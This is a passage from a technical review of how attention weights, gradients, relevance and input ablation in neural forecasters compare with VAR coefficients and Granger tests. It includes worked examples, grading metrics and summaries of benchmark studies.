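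The product also fails when effects in opposite directions cancel. Two ReLUs can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The input weights are 1 and −1 and both output weights are 1, so the product is zero even though the forecast depends entirely on $x$. Taking absolute values before multiplying gives a score of 2, which corrects this case, but it can also give a nonzero score to an input the forecast ignores. If both input weights are 1 and the output weights are 1 and −1, the score is still 2 even though the forecast does not depend on $x$.

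### A single attention head beside a VAR

Attention weights seem to avoid this problem because the network computes them afresh for each window and they directly determine how much each part of the window contributes. Chen and Wang write out the calculation for a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of weights, in a network that treats each time step as one token (a unit of input). The latest step supplies a vector called the query, $\mathbf q$, and the step at lag $k$ supplies a key, $\mathbf k_k$. The weight on lag $k$ is

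$$w_k=\frac{\exp(\mathbf q^\top\mathbf k_k/\sqrt m)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\exp(\mathbf q^\top\mathbf k_l/\sqrt m)}$$

where $m$ is the length of the query and $L$ is the context length. Each step also supplies a value vector, and the head averages these using the weights. If the maps from the data to the values and from the average to the forecast are linear, they combine into a single $d\times d$ matrix $M$. Leaving out constants, the head and the VAR are

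$$\text{head:}\;\;\hat{\mathbf v}(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{L}w_k\,M\,\mathbf v(t-k)\qquad\qquad\text{VAR:}\;\;\hat{\mathbf v}(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}A_k\,\mathbf v(t-k)$$

So the head is a VAR whose lag matrices are all copies of $M$, scaled by non-negative weights that change from window to window.

The three-variable process needs two heads, because $A_1$ and $A_2$ are not multiples of each other. One head puts nearly all its weight on lag 1 and uses $M=A_1$, and the other does the same for lag 2 with $M=A_2$. The network must also receive information about each step's position, because a key computed only from the data doesn't show how old the data are. The attention map averaged over the two heads gives each lag half the weight in every window.

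The map correctly shows that the network uses both lags, but it doesn't show that only $x$ matters at lag 2, because the weight applies to the whole time step and only $M$ distinguishes the variables. The map would be the same if the coefficient from $x$ to $y$ were −0.6 or 0.006 instead of 0.6, because only the second head's $M$ would change. If the series were pure noise, the weights would still add up to one, with $M$ close to zero. In this example, multiplying each head's weight by its $M$ and adding up the results recovers $A_1$ and $A_2$, but the attention weights alone do not. Chen and Wang also caution that the weights are not tests of Granger non-causality.

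The choice of token affects how well attention weights distinguish variables and lags. With one token per variable, as in the iTransformer, the weights distinguish variables but not lags. With patches of 16 time steps, one weight covers 16 lags. Wang and colleagues use one token for each variable at each lag, so their attention maps separate both. For three variables and a context of 96 steps, this makes 288 tokens and 82,944 weights per head and layer. The weights still have no sign and do not account for the value map.

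Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing of inputs in deep networks by combining attention weights across layers, but Wang and colleagues regard it as a heuristic because it still uses only attention weights. Earlier methods used attention in the same way with other networks. IMV-LSTM, which Tank and colleagues used for comparison, adds up the attention weights in a recurrent network, and TCDF combines the attention scores of a convolutional network with a permutation test.

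### Attention that can be written as a VAR

Lu and Yang (2025), in *Linear Transformers as VAR Models*, showed that one kind of attention does have a signed matrix for each past step. Linear attention, in its simplest form, drops the exponential and the division, and uses the product of query and key directly as the weight. With $\mathbf q_t$ for the query at time $t$, and $\mathbf k_s$ and $\mathbf u_s$ for the key and value at time $s$, the output is

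$$\mathbf o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(\mathbf q_t^\top\mathbf k_s)\,\mathbf u_s=\sum_{s\le t}\underbrace{(\mathbf u_s\mathbf q_t^\top)}_{A_{t,s}}\,\mathbf k_s$$

The second form follows because $\mathbf q_t^\top\mathbf k_s$ is a single number and can go on either side of $\mathbf u_s$. It is a VAR with changing coefficients, with the keys in place of the observations.

These coefficients differ from those of an ordinary VAR. A key is usually a learned combination of variables, so scoring $x$ itself requires translating back through the key map. Each $A_{t,s}$ has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row. The matrix $A_1$ of the three-variable process has rank 3, so reproducing it takes at least three heads.

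The coefficients also depend on the data they multiply, so they are not derivatives. In a one-variable layer whose query, key and value all equal the observation, the output is $x(t)\sum_s x(s)^2$. The VAR form gives an earlier observation $x(s)$ the coefficient $x(t)x(s)$, but the derivative with respect to $x(s)$ is $2x(t)x(s)$. Comparing such a model with a fitted VAR therefore requires choosing between the coefficient and the derivative.

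Stacking layers in the usual way destroys the VAR form, and Lu and Yang give several reasons. Each VAR layer moves the series forward by one time step, so several layers would move it forward by several steps, but the model is trained to predict only one. In addition, each layer of a standard transformer adds a correction to a running representation, which drifts away from the original observations.

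Their redesigned network, SAMoVAR, places the linear attention layers directly after one another, with no other processing in between. With the key maps of the later layers fixed to the identity, the coefficients of layer $l$ on the original keys are

$$B^{(l)}_{t,s}=\sum_{r=s}^{t}A^{(l)}_{t,r}\,B^{(l-1)}_{r,s},\qquad B^{(1)}_{t,s}=A^{(1)}_{t,s}$$

Each term follows one path from time $s$ to time $t$ through intermediate steps. With three layers and two moments ten steps apart, there are $\binom{12}{2}=66$ paths, so the total can have a much higher rank than any single layer's matrix. The total corresponds to a VAR coefficient. Lu and Yang present the paths as an aid to interpretation, but a path through the network's calculation isn't evidence of a chain such as $x\to y\to z$ in the data.

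### Derivatives

For any differentiable network, one can take the derivative of the forecast for variable $i$ with respect to $v_j(t-k)$, which measures how sensitive the forecast is to small changes in that input. In a VAR, this derivative is the coefficient. In a nonlinear network, it varies from window to window, so the result depends on how one averages it. If the network has learned $y(t)=x(t-1)^2+\text{noise}$, with $x$ standard normal, the derivative is $2x(t-1)$. Its mean is 0, its mean absolute value is about 1.6 and its mean square is 4.

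Suryadi and colleagues score each input by the absolute value of the mean derivative. This score suits effects with a constant direction but is zero in this example. Like Tank and colleagues, they train one network per target. They also include the present values of the other variables, because an effect can occur between two measurements, and add up the scores at lags 0 and 1. To turn scores into links, they train the network three times and keep the inputs that rank at the top in every run.

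Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, train a single network for all the targets and put the sparsity penalty on the derivatives. Halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's doesn't change the derivatives, so such rescaling can't reduce the penalty. Their score averages the absolute derivatives over lags, which gives a variable-level graph.

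To decide which scores are large enough, Liu and colleagues make artificial copies of the data. They break each series into waves of different frequencies, keep the size of each wave and shift its timing at random. Each copy has the same autocorrelation as the original but no links to the other series. They retrain the network on many of these artificial datasets, calculate how often a score from artificial data is at least as large as the real one, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to the resulting p-values. This is closer to a Granger test than most readouts are, but it requires training the network many times.

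### When does a nonzero derivative mean a link?

Wang and colleagues proved a theorem about this. Let $p(v_i(t)\mid\text{past})$ be the true probability density of the target given all the past values in the window, and define

$$H=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial\ln p\big(v_i(t)\mid\text{past}\big)}{\partial v_j(t-k)}\right)^2\right]$$

$H$ is the average squared sensitivity of the distribution of the target, $v_i(t)$, to one input, $v_j(t-k)$. Under four assumptions and some technical conditions, $H$ is positive exactly when that input is a direct cause of the target.

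Wang and colleagues' first assumption, conditional exogeneity, allows unobserved influences but requires them to be unrelated to the other inputs once the target's direct causes are known. The assumption fails for a shop whose promotions always precede a holiday if the holiday calendar is unobserved.

The next assumption is that no variable affects another within the same time step. Daily data would violate this if a morning price change affected sales that afternoon. The window must also contain every lag that matters. Otherwise an unlinked input can have a nonzero derivative because it is correlated with a linked input outside the window. With a context length of 1, for example, $x(t-1)$ can act as a proxy for $x(t-2)$.

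The last assumption, faithfulness, is that every link is detectable in the distribution. Suppose $y(t)$ is the sign of $x(t-1)$ times symmetric noise. Changing $x(t-1)$ from positive to negative would flip the sign of $y(t)$ but leave its distribution unchanged, so no readout based on prediction could find this link. Wang and colleagues argue that exact cancellations of this kind practically never occur.

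The proof shows that, under faithfulness, $H=0$ exactly when there is no link. If there is no link, the target's distribution does not depend on the input once the direct causes are known, so the derivative is zero everywhere and $H=0$. Conversely, if $H=0$, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the density does not change as the input varies with the others held fixed. The target is then independent of the input given all the others, and by faithfulness there is no link.

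Even without the four assumptions, the technical conditions ensure that $H=0$ exactly when the input adds nothing to a prediction of the target's whole distribution from the other inputs. This is Granger non-causality for a single lag. A Granger test or a VAR is therefore a suitable reference for derivatives even if the links are not causal, as long as both are computed from the same inputs. The technical conditions exclude cases such as one input always being exactly twice another.

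If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$ and the best forecast is $f$, then

$$H=\frac{G}{\sigma^2},\qquad G=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_j(t-k)}\right)^2\right]$$

For the link from $x(t-2)$ to $y(t)$, $G=0.6^2=0.36$. With other kinds of noise, $G$ can be zero when $H$ is not. For example, if $y(t)$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $e^{x(t-1)}$, the forecast is always zero, so $G=0$, but $H=\tfrac12$. Wang and colleagues train their transformer on squared error and estimate $G$, so in practice they look for links that affect the mean.

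The theorem describes the true distribution, so it applies to a network only as far as the network's derivatives match the true ones. Accurate forecasts don't ensure that they match. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a forecast changes it by at most 0.01, but adds about 0.5 to the mean squared derivative, more than the 0.36 of the real link above. Trained networks are usually smoother than that, though squared error does little to make them smooth. Estimated derivatives are almost never exactly zero, so one needs a cutoff to decide which inputs count as links. Wang and colleagues keep a fixed number of inputs per target.

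They also replace the derivative with layer-wise relevance propagation, partly because raw gradients are noisy. This method divides the forecast among the previous layer's units in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer back to the inputs. Their version amounts to multiplying each input by a modified derivative, and they average the absolute value of the result. For a linear model, this is the size of the coefficient times the average size of the input.

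Relevance therefore doesn't depend on whether prices are in dollars or cents, but it does depend on where the scale puts zero. A temperature that stays near 15 °C gets a score about 19 times higher when recorded in kelvin, even if the forecasts are identical. Plain derivatives depend on the unit but not on the zero point. For linear models, standardizing every series to mean 0 and variance 1 first removes both problems. In nonlinear models, relevance and derivatives can still rank inputs differently, because relevance gives less weight to slopes where the input is close to zero.

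### Removing an input

Tank and colleagues included a neural version of the classical Granger test among their comparisons. It scores each series by how much a recurrent network's loss rises when that series is withheld. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, argue that this kind of comparison makes special architectures unnecessary. A single, well-regularized network may learn the Granger structure just by learning to predict all the series together, without a sparsity penalty, and comparing its errors with and without a series can then uncover that structure.

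Their method sets the entire past of variable $j$ to zero in the trained network's input and measures the change in error for target $i$:

$$\Delta_{j\to i}=\mathbb E\big[(v_i(t)-f_i(\mathbf m\odot\mathbf u))^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(v_i(t)-f_i(\mathbf u))^2\big]$$

Here $\mathbf m\odot\mathbf u$ is the input with variable $j$ set to zero. To get a range of results, Sultan and Ombao repeat the forecast many times with dropout, which switches off hidden units at random. Their score is the share of repetitions in which removing variable $j$ increases the error. This share isn't a p-value, because all the repetitions use the same test data. A useless variable that happens to help slightly on those data could therefore help in nearly every repetition.

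Setting an input to zero also gives a different result from refitting the model without it. Suppose a network has learned the three-variable process exactly. Setting the past of $x$ to zero raises the error variance for $y$ from 1 to 1.48, because the forecast loses the term $0.6\,x(t-2)$. Refitting without $x$ raises it only to about 1.44, because the new model can partly reconstruct $x$ from the past of $y$. The gap is small here, but it can be large when source and target are strongly correlated, because zeroing avoids the shrinkage that Cattafesta and colleagues found for refitting.

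Sultan and Ombao also tried hiding random series during training so that the network would learn to forecast without them. This should bring the result closer to refitting.

Even for a perfectly trained network, the readouts measure different things. These are the scores for the two true links into $y$ in the three-variable process, with Gaussian noise and the original units:

| Readout | $x(t-2)$ | $y(t-1)$ | Ratio |
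|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Mean squared derivative | 0.36 | 0.09 | 4.0 |
| Mean absolute relevance | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Error increase after zeroing | 0.48 | 0.16 | 2.9 |

All four rank $x(t-2)$ first. If the standard deviation of $y$ were more than twice that of $x$, relevance and zeroing would reverse the order, while the derivatives would not.

Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, measure how a trained network's forecasts change when an input is altered, rather than how its errors change when the input is removed. They set one variable to an extreme value, usually its observed maximum, at a single time step and record how much the forecasts change at each later step. The delay of the largest change is the estimated lag. In the three-variable process, changing $x$ at time 0 would change the forecast of $y$ at time 2. The network still receives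 the recorded values of $y$, so no one-step forecast of $z$ would change, and the indirect effect of $x$ on $z$ would not appear as a link.

Redden and colleagues adapt the idea behind BIC to choose the number of links. For each candidate graph, they hide every input that the graph leaves out, measure the trained network's error, and add a penalty for each link. They interpret the result as the structure that the network relies on, which matches the structure of the data only under further assumptions. Their procedure keeps only the stronger direction for each pair of variables, so the resulting graph can't include feedback between two series. It also changes one variable at a time, so it may miss effects that require two variables to change together.

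## How is a network's structure scored against a classical answer?

These comparisons use classical methods in three ways. A simulated VAR generates data whose structure is known. A VAR or a set of Granger tests fitted to real data provides an estimated structure as the reference. A classical method can also serve as a competing method, applied to the same data as the network and scored separately.

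### Simulator, reference and rival

*CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates sparse VARs with 10 or 15 variables and 500 or 1,000 time steps. It runs eleven methods on the data, including neural networks, a fitted VAR and linear Granger tests, and scores each against the simulated coefficients. The fitted VAR has an advantage because its equation has the same form as the simulator's. A network that ties with it has learned well, but there is still no reason to prefer the network on linear data. The benchmark also includes data from nonlinear equations, where the VAR has the wrong form.

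A simulation can only test a method on links that the data could reveal. Ferdous and Gani (2026) state in *Composable Causality* that enough data from a stationary VAR with Gaussian noise identify all the lagged links if the data include all common causes, effects within a time step don't form a cycle, and no effects cancel out. The direction of an effect within a time step may remain undetermined, so getting it wrong is not necessarily the method's fault.

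Simulated VARs are also much tidier than real data. *CausalTime* (2023) tries to generate more realistic series that still have a known graph. It trains a network on real series, uses attributions to extract a graph, and then generates new series for which a graph is known. *CausalTime* says the extracted graph is not the true graph of the real series, and the method works even if the attributions are wrong about those series.

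Simple methods can be hard to beat. *Causal structure learning from time series* (Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes four linear methods, each a few lines of code, that won a 2019 competition on finding links in climate-like data. They came first in 18 of the 34 categories and a close second in 13. Beating other networks is therefore not enough to show that the data required a network.

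A fitted reference can show whether a network and a linear method find the same links in real data. It can also help describe a dataset before anyone examines a network's internals.

### Do forecasting benchmarks contain links between series?

PatchTST, which forecasts each series from its own history, often does better on popular benchmarks than networks that combine the series. Either these networks are bad at using the other series, or the other series contain little extra information. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) used Granger tests to investigate this.

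They compared seven standard datasets on electricity, traffic, weather and transformer temperatures with six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum. From each dataset they took the first 1,000 time steps, dropped one series from every pair with a correlation above 0.95, and differenced the series that failed a stationarity test. They then ran a bivariate F test on each ordered pair, using 20 randomly chosen series if there were more. These are the averages:

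| Lags | Standard: mean F | Standard: pairs rejected | Chaotic: mean F | Chaotic: pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.46 | 61% | 335.21 | 73% |
| 96 | 1.40 | 45% | 88.50 | 68% |
| 192 | 1.23 | 27% | 35.29 | 63% |

Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that series are weakly linked in the standard datasets and strongly linked in the chaotic systems. The forecasts fit this pattern. Network versions that treat each series separately won 21 of 28 comparisons on the standard datasets, while versions that combine the series won 18 of 24 on the chaotic systems.

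The chaotic group's average comes mostly from two versions of the Lorenz system, which have mean F statistics of 1,379 and 579 at 30 lags. The other four systems average about 13. The tests rejected the null hypothesis for 93% of pairs in the Electricity data and 94% in Traffic, but for only 33% in one of the chaotic systems.

The drop in F at longer lags also comes partly from how F is calculated. For Electricity, the mean F fell from 4.34 with 30 lags to 1.21 with 192. Useless predictors give an F of about 1, so the part above 1 shrank by a factor of 16. But F divides the improvement by the number of added coefficients, and there are over six times as many with 192 lags. When this and the shorter usable record are taken into account, leaving out the other series raises the error variance by roughly 11% with 30 lags and 6 or 7% with 192, so the benefit of including them falls by less than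 half.

On Electricity, the separate versions of all four architectures forecast better than the combined ones, even though almost every pair of series had a significant link at 30 lags. One reason could be that the tests concern the next hour, while the forecasts extend 96 to 720 hours ahead. The tests are also bivariate, so households with similar daily routines can appear to predict each other. PatchTST's learned structure would miss every link between series if it were graded against these tests, yet PatchTST forecasts better than the version that can use those links.

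### Attributions beside Granger tests on real data

Studies that grade a network's attributions against Granger tests on real data seem rare. *DynSHAP* (2026) runs Granger tests on medical records, but only to show that patients' measurements depend on earlier ones and to argue that attributions should account for this dependence.

The closest example uses a tree-based model instead of a neural network. Lee (2026), in *Explainable machine learning framework with Granger-based temporal predictive validation*, predicted South Korea's monthly health insurance spending from past spending and 60 economic and social indicators. Lee ranked the indicators by SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. Lee then ran Granger tests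 on the top-ranked indicators, and only some remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

This doesn't show that the attributions of the other indicators were wrong. The model predicted each month's spending from the same month's indicators, while the tests checked whether earlier months' indicators helped predict it. The tests also used differenced series. Many indicators were nearly interchangeable, with 277 of the 1,770 pairs correlated at 0.9 or more in absolute value, so SHAP could divide the credit among them in many ways. Lee uses the rankings to choose candidates for testing, which seems the right use for them.

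Shapley values and Granger tests measure different things, even on the same data. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), a study of models that predict how people move, points out two differences. A Granger test refits the model, but the paper's Shapley analysis doesn't, and neither does zeroing an input. The Shapley analysis also averages over subsets of the other variables, while a Granger test always includes all of them.

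### Which classical number should rank the links?

A classical method produces several numbers for each link, and they can rank the links differently. P-values depend on the length of the record, and Geweke's measure shrinks when sources are correlated. Coefficients have neither problem, but they depend on units. If $y$ is recorded in cents instead of dollars, the coefficient from $x$ to $y$ in the three-variable process goes from 0.6 to 60, and the one from $y$ to $z$ goes from 0.7 to 0.007. The coefficient from $x(t-1)$ to $z(t)$ is truly zero, but with 200 observations its estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so a ranking by size would probably put it above the real link from $y$ to $z$.

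Even so, Weichwald and colleagues found that raw coefficients worked considerably better than test statistics in the competition. One of their methods fits VARs with random numbers of lags to random resamples of the data, adds up the absolute coefficients, and keeps the largest total over lags for each pair of variables. This method and their others were less accurate when they standardized the data or ranked links by t-statistics.

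They think this happens because variance tends to build up along a chain of effects. In the three-variable process, where all the noises have variance 1, the variances of $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 1.33, 1.81 and 2.15. Standardizing therefore shrinks the real link from $x$ to $y$, multiplying its coefficient by 0.86, and magnifies the noise in the false link from $y$ to $x$, multiplying its coefficient by 1.17. T-statistics have a similar effect because they multiply the coefficient by the ratio of the source's residual standard deviation to the target's.

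To test this explanation, Weichwald and colleagues simulated 50 variables without a time dimension, with 200 observations and 100 repetitions. Raw coefficients ranked the links better than t-statistics when the noises had equal variance. The two did about equally well when the variables were rescaled to equal variance, and t-statistics did better when the variance fell along the chain. So raw coefficients are better only if the units happen to preserve this clue. Sea-level pressure at several weather stations might qualify, but a mixture of prices, temperatures and visitor numbers has no natural common scale.

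Ferdous and Gani call this a shortcut and standardize their simulated data to remove it. Standardizing seems right for checking a network too, since otherwise a readout could score well just by favoring arrows toward the variables with the largest variance.

Another way to choose the classical number is to treat the VAR as a forecaster and apply the same readout used on the network. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) checks its attributions against a linear forecaster in a similar way. It replaces all the past values with their averages, restores them one at a time in random order, and credits each value with the resulting reduction in squared error. For a linear model, one random order and its reverse are enough to give the exact Shapley values.

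For the true equation of $y$ in the three-variable process, the average credit is about 0.56 for $x(t-2)$ and 0.25 for $y(t-1)$. These sum to 0.81, the variance of $y$ that the past explains. Setting one input at a time to zero gave 0.48 and 0.16, because that method leaves out what the two inputs contribute through their correlation. A network that had learned the equation perfectly should therefore score 0.56 and 0.25 on this readout. Comparing those scores with the coefficients 0.6 and 0.3 would wrongly suggest an error.

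### From a table of scores to a grade

A readout usually gives a score for every window, source, target and lag. The first step is to average these scores over windows, usually after taking absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. A variable-level graph also requires combining the lags.

*Transforming Causality* (2025) scores each target's inputs by dividing their gradients by the largest one, so even a target that nothing predicts has one input with a score of 1. It draws an arrow from a source to the target if the source's highest score at any lag reaches a chosen cutoff. Adding up the scores across lags instead favors weak scores spread over a long context. With 96 lags, a useless variable that scores 0.01 at each lag totals 0.96, more than the 0.6 of a real link at a single lag. But the highest score can miss a real effect that is spread thinly over a whole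 day.

The next step is usually to drop the self-links, which run from each variable's past to its own present. Yi and colleagues leave them out because they are typically the easiest to find.

Suppose a readout of the three-variable process covers three candidate lags. Its highest scores, in order, are for $x\to y$ at lag 1, $y\to z$ at lag 1, and $x\to y$ at lag 2. Without self-links there are six ordered pairs, so the lag-level graph has $6\times3=18$ candidate links. The only two true links are those ranked second and third.

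At variable level, $x\to y$ ranks first and $y\to z$ second, so the ranking is perfect. At lag level, a false link ranks above both true ones. There are $2\times16=32$ ways to pair a true link with a false one, and the true link ranks higher in 30 of them, so the AUROC is $30/32\approx0.94$.

Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is much lower. It averages the precision at each true link, meaning the share of links ranked that high or higher that are true. Here the true links rank second and third, so the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3, and their average is 0.58. The usual chance level is the share of true links among all candidates, or $2/18\approx0.11$. That figure suits long lists, but random orderings of these 18 links average about 0.24.

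The same readout looks much better with self-links. If it correctly puts each variable's own previous value at the top, followed by the same three links as before, the grades are as follows:

| Graph | Candidates | True links | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable level, no self-links | 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lag level, no self-links | 18 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Lag level, with self-links | 27 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

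The AUROC also depends on the number of candidate lags, so it means little unless that number is known. With 96 lags instead of three, and the same three links ranked at the top, the AUROC without self-links rises to 0.998, because the true links now outrank all but one of the 574 absent links. Average precision stays at 0.58, which makes it the more informative score for long contexts.

Some studies instead turn the scores into a definite graph and report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported links that are true) and recall (the share of true links reported). Wang and colleagues keep the $k$ highest-scoring inputs for each target. In the three-variable process, counting self-links, $x$ has one true input and $y$ and $z$ have two each. With $k=2$, the graph must include a false link into $x$, so even a perfect ranking gets an F1 of only 0.91.

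Wang and colleagues' alternative is to keep every input whose share of the target's total relevance is above average. With three variables and three lags, the cutoff is 1/9. With 96 lags it is 1/288, so a useless input counts as a link if it gets just 0.35% of the relevance. They found that this rule tends to give lower F1 scores than the fixed number as the context grows.

The score also depends on how the researchers chose the method's settings. Yi and colleagues report each method at the settings that gave the best AUPRC, which requires knowing the true graph. Ferdous and Gani also use the true graph, but they choose settings on a separate simulated record and then test on ten others. They still call their results optimistic, since nobody has the true graph in a real application. Their ten test records differ only in the noise, so the reported spread doesn't show how much the results would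 vary with other coefficients.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

As the first section showed, the past of $x$ helps to forecast $z$ two steps ahead but not one step ahead. A network that predicts several steps at once can therefore lose points against a one-step reference answer for correctly using $x$ to forecast $z$. *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series* (Dufour and Renault, 1998) derives the general conditions under which one series doesn't help to predict another at any horizon up to a given one.

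Dufour, Pelletier and Renault (2006), in *Short run and long run causality in time series*, give a rule for the coefficients at longer horizons. Write $A_k^{(h)}$ for the matrix that multiplies $\mathbf v(t+1-k)$ in the best forecast of $\mathbf v(t+h)$. Then

$$A_k^{(h+1)}=A_{k+1}^{(h)}+A_1^{(h)}A_k,\qquad A_k^{(1)}=A_k$$

with $A_{p+1}^{(h)}=0$. For $z$ in the three-variable process, the three-step forecast is

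$$\hat z(t+3)=0.42\,x(t)+0.21\,x(t-1)+0.133\,y(t)+0.008\,z(t)$$

So $x$ matters more than $y$ here, although the one-step graph has no arrow from $x$ to $z$. If a network predicts four steps at once, and the readout sums over the lags and averages over the four steps, then for a perfect network the score for target $z$ is 0.39 from $x$ and 0.31 from $y$. Grading against the one-step VAR would count the link from $x$, the network's strongest link into $z$ from another variable, as a false positive.

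To test for links at horizon $h$, Dufour and colleagues regress the value $h$ steps ahead directly on the last $p$ values of all the series, then run a Wald test on the source's coefficients. Forecast errors for neighboring dates overlap when $h$ is greater than 1, so the test needs a covariance matrix that allows for correlation between them. Dufour and colleagues recommend bootstrap methods as an alternative, because the usual chi-squared threshold can be unreliable when the system has many variables or lags. Checking horizons up to $(d-2)p+1$, which is three in the example, is enough to rule out an effect at any horizon.

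The lag labels on the map can cause a separate error. The best two-step forecast of $y$ is $0.6\,x(t)+0.18\,x(t-1)+0.09\,y(t)$. Its main input, $x(t)$, is two steps before the target, so its lag is 2, as in the original equation. But $x(t)$ is also the latest value in the window, so software that numbers inputs back from the end of the window would label it 1. A grader who took that number for the lag would count a correct link as wrong.

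Attention weights often can't be matched to a single forecast horizon. In the direct multi-step forecaster that Chen and Wang describe, all horizons share the same attention weights, and only the final matrices that produce the forecasts differ. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues compute a separate score for each combination of variable, past time step and forecast step, so one can compare the scores for each forecast step with the VAR coefficients for that horizon.

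### Patches, normalization and differencing

When a transformer groups time steps into patches, its attention gives each patch a single score and doesn't distinguish the lags within it. Suppose each token covers 16 steps of one variable, and the attention for target $y$ correctly goes to the latest patch of $x$. If the grader assigns that patch's score to all 16 lags, the true lag ties with 15 false ones, and precision is 1/16. Grading by patch would count the same answer as fully correct. The lags in a patch also depend on the forecast horizon. The latest patch covers lags 1 to 16 for a forecast one step ahead, but lags 10 to 25 for a forecast ten steps ahead. Gradients can distinguish lags within a patch because one can trace them back to individual time steps.

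Many forecasters also normalize each window. They subtract the window's mean from each series, divide by its standard deviation, and reverse both steps after forecasting. Take only the mean, $m$, and suppose a network with a context length of 96 predicts that $x$ will keep half of its latest deviation from it:

$$\hat x(t)=m+0.5\,\big(x(t-1)-m\big)=0.5\,x(t-1)+0.5\,m$$

Every value in the window contributes to the mean $m$, so each lag gets an extra derivative of $0.5/96\approx0.005$. Over lags 2 to 96, these add up to 0.49, almost as much as the 0.505 at lag 1. These derivatives are correct because the forecast depends on the whole window, but a VAR fitted to the original series has no term for the window mean. Taking derivatives with respect to the normalized values, with the mean held fixed, gives 0.5 at lag 1 and zero elsewhere. This is easier to compare with a VAR but leaves out the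 network's use of the mean.

Removing the normalization to get a cleaner map can make the network's forecasts better or worse. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested Crossformer, a transformer that combines series, with and without normalization. Normalization reduced the error from 0.537 to 0.322 on one of the electrical transformer temperature datasets but raised it from 0.276 to 0.453 on a chaotic system.

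Differencing instead alters the classical model's coefficients. Dufour and colleagues show that when changes replace levels as predictors, the coefficient on each change is the sum of the level coefficients up to that lag, with one term left over for the oldest level. For example, $x(t-2)$ equals $x(t-6)$ plus the four changes between them. In a regression of $y$ on changes in $x$ at lags 1 to 5, the single coefficient of 0.6 at lag 2 therefore becomes 0.6 at each of lags 2 to 5. A network trained on levels that correctly uses only lag 2 would then appear to miss the links at lags 3, 4 and 5.

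The opposite can happen if $y$ responds to the latest change in $x$. A model fitted to changes then needs one coefficient, while a network trained on levels needs two coefficients with opposite signs, at lags 1 and 2. In both cases, one can rewrite the classical equation in levels before comparing it with the network.

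## What have comparisons with known structure found?

Simulated data offer the most direct check on a readout. Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) made an early check of this kind in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*. They tested four forecasters on ten datasets they had simulated. The designers of these forecasters offer the attention weights as an explanation of the forecasts.

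### Accurate forecasts with wrong attention maps

Three of the four networks (seq2graph, DA-RNN and IMV-LSTM) are recurrent, and the fourth, TCDF, is convolutional. Each network received the last 10 time steps as input, which covered every true lag, and had about 17,000 steps to learn from.

In one dataset, each of five series depends only on its own values 3 and 7 steps ago. A correct map would give each series a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the others. The seq2graph weights were all between 0.18 and 0.22, close to the 0.20 that equal weighting would give, and they varied between runs by more than that range. TCDF found no false links, but it detected the last series' dependence on itself in only 10% of runs. In another dataset, two series drive each other and neither depends on its own past. TCDF always identified a single series as the source of both, the first in 70% of runs and the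 second in 30%.

IMV-LSTM was the exception, as it identified the right series in both datasets, though with low confidence in the second. It got the lags wrong, however, because its weights over time were skewed toward the end of the window instead of lags 3 and 7. Barić and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent layers. A recurrent network's state at the latest step already summarizes the earlier ones, so a large weight on that state does not necessarily mean that the latest input matters.

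A map can be wrong because the network learned the wrong thing or because the readout misrepresents what it learned. Forecast errors help to distinguish these cases. In a dataset where one series drives all the others, DA-RNN's attention weights were nearly uniform, but its mean squared error was 0.0023, compared with 0.0178 for ES-RNN, a strong forecaster that uses only the target's own past. DA-RNN was therefore almost certainly using the driving series, even though its attention weights did not reflect this. Such a mismatch can easily occur because the weights only rescale the inputs to a recurrent layer, which can still select the relevant one.

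The opposite seems to have happened with IMV-LSTM on a dataset where two of the four series switch between drivers, depending on an earlier value of the first series. The map from IMV-LSTM wrongly showed both switching series depending on their own past. But the network's error of 0.258 was no better than ES-RNN's 0.250, so it had probably not learned the switching rule. The map may therefore have described the network fairly well.

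Some of the other failures are weak evidence about either the network or the readout. Barić and colleagues also used the logistic map, $x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n)$, which settles at a constant for $r=1.5$ and comes close to chaos at $r\approx3.57$. The IMV-LSTM map was completely wrong at 1.5 and almost right at 3.57. In a constant series every past value predicts the next one perfectly, so no method based on prediction could find the true link.

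Barić and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not compare them with a Granger test or a VAR. Most of their datasets without switching are linear, or linear inside a simple squashing function, so a VAR would have been a strong baseline. It would have needed some care because several of the processes have unit roots. In the first dataset, for example, the coefficients at lags 3 and 7 are both ½ and sum to one, so a Granger test would need Toda and Yamamoto's extra lag.

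### Narrower tests in 2025 and 2026

Lu and Yang tested SAMoVAR, their linear-attention network, on pairs of series from many random VARs. They trained it on processes with one to three lags and tested it on processes with three to five. The network received 64 time steps and had to predict the next one, so it had to infer each pair's coefficients from those steps. A layer with fixed VAR weights did well in training but poorly on new processes, while SAMoVAR did well on both.

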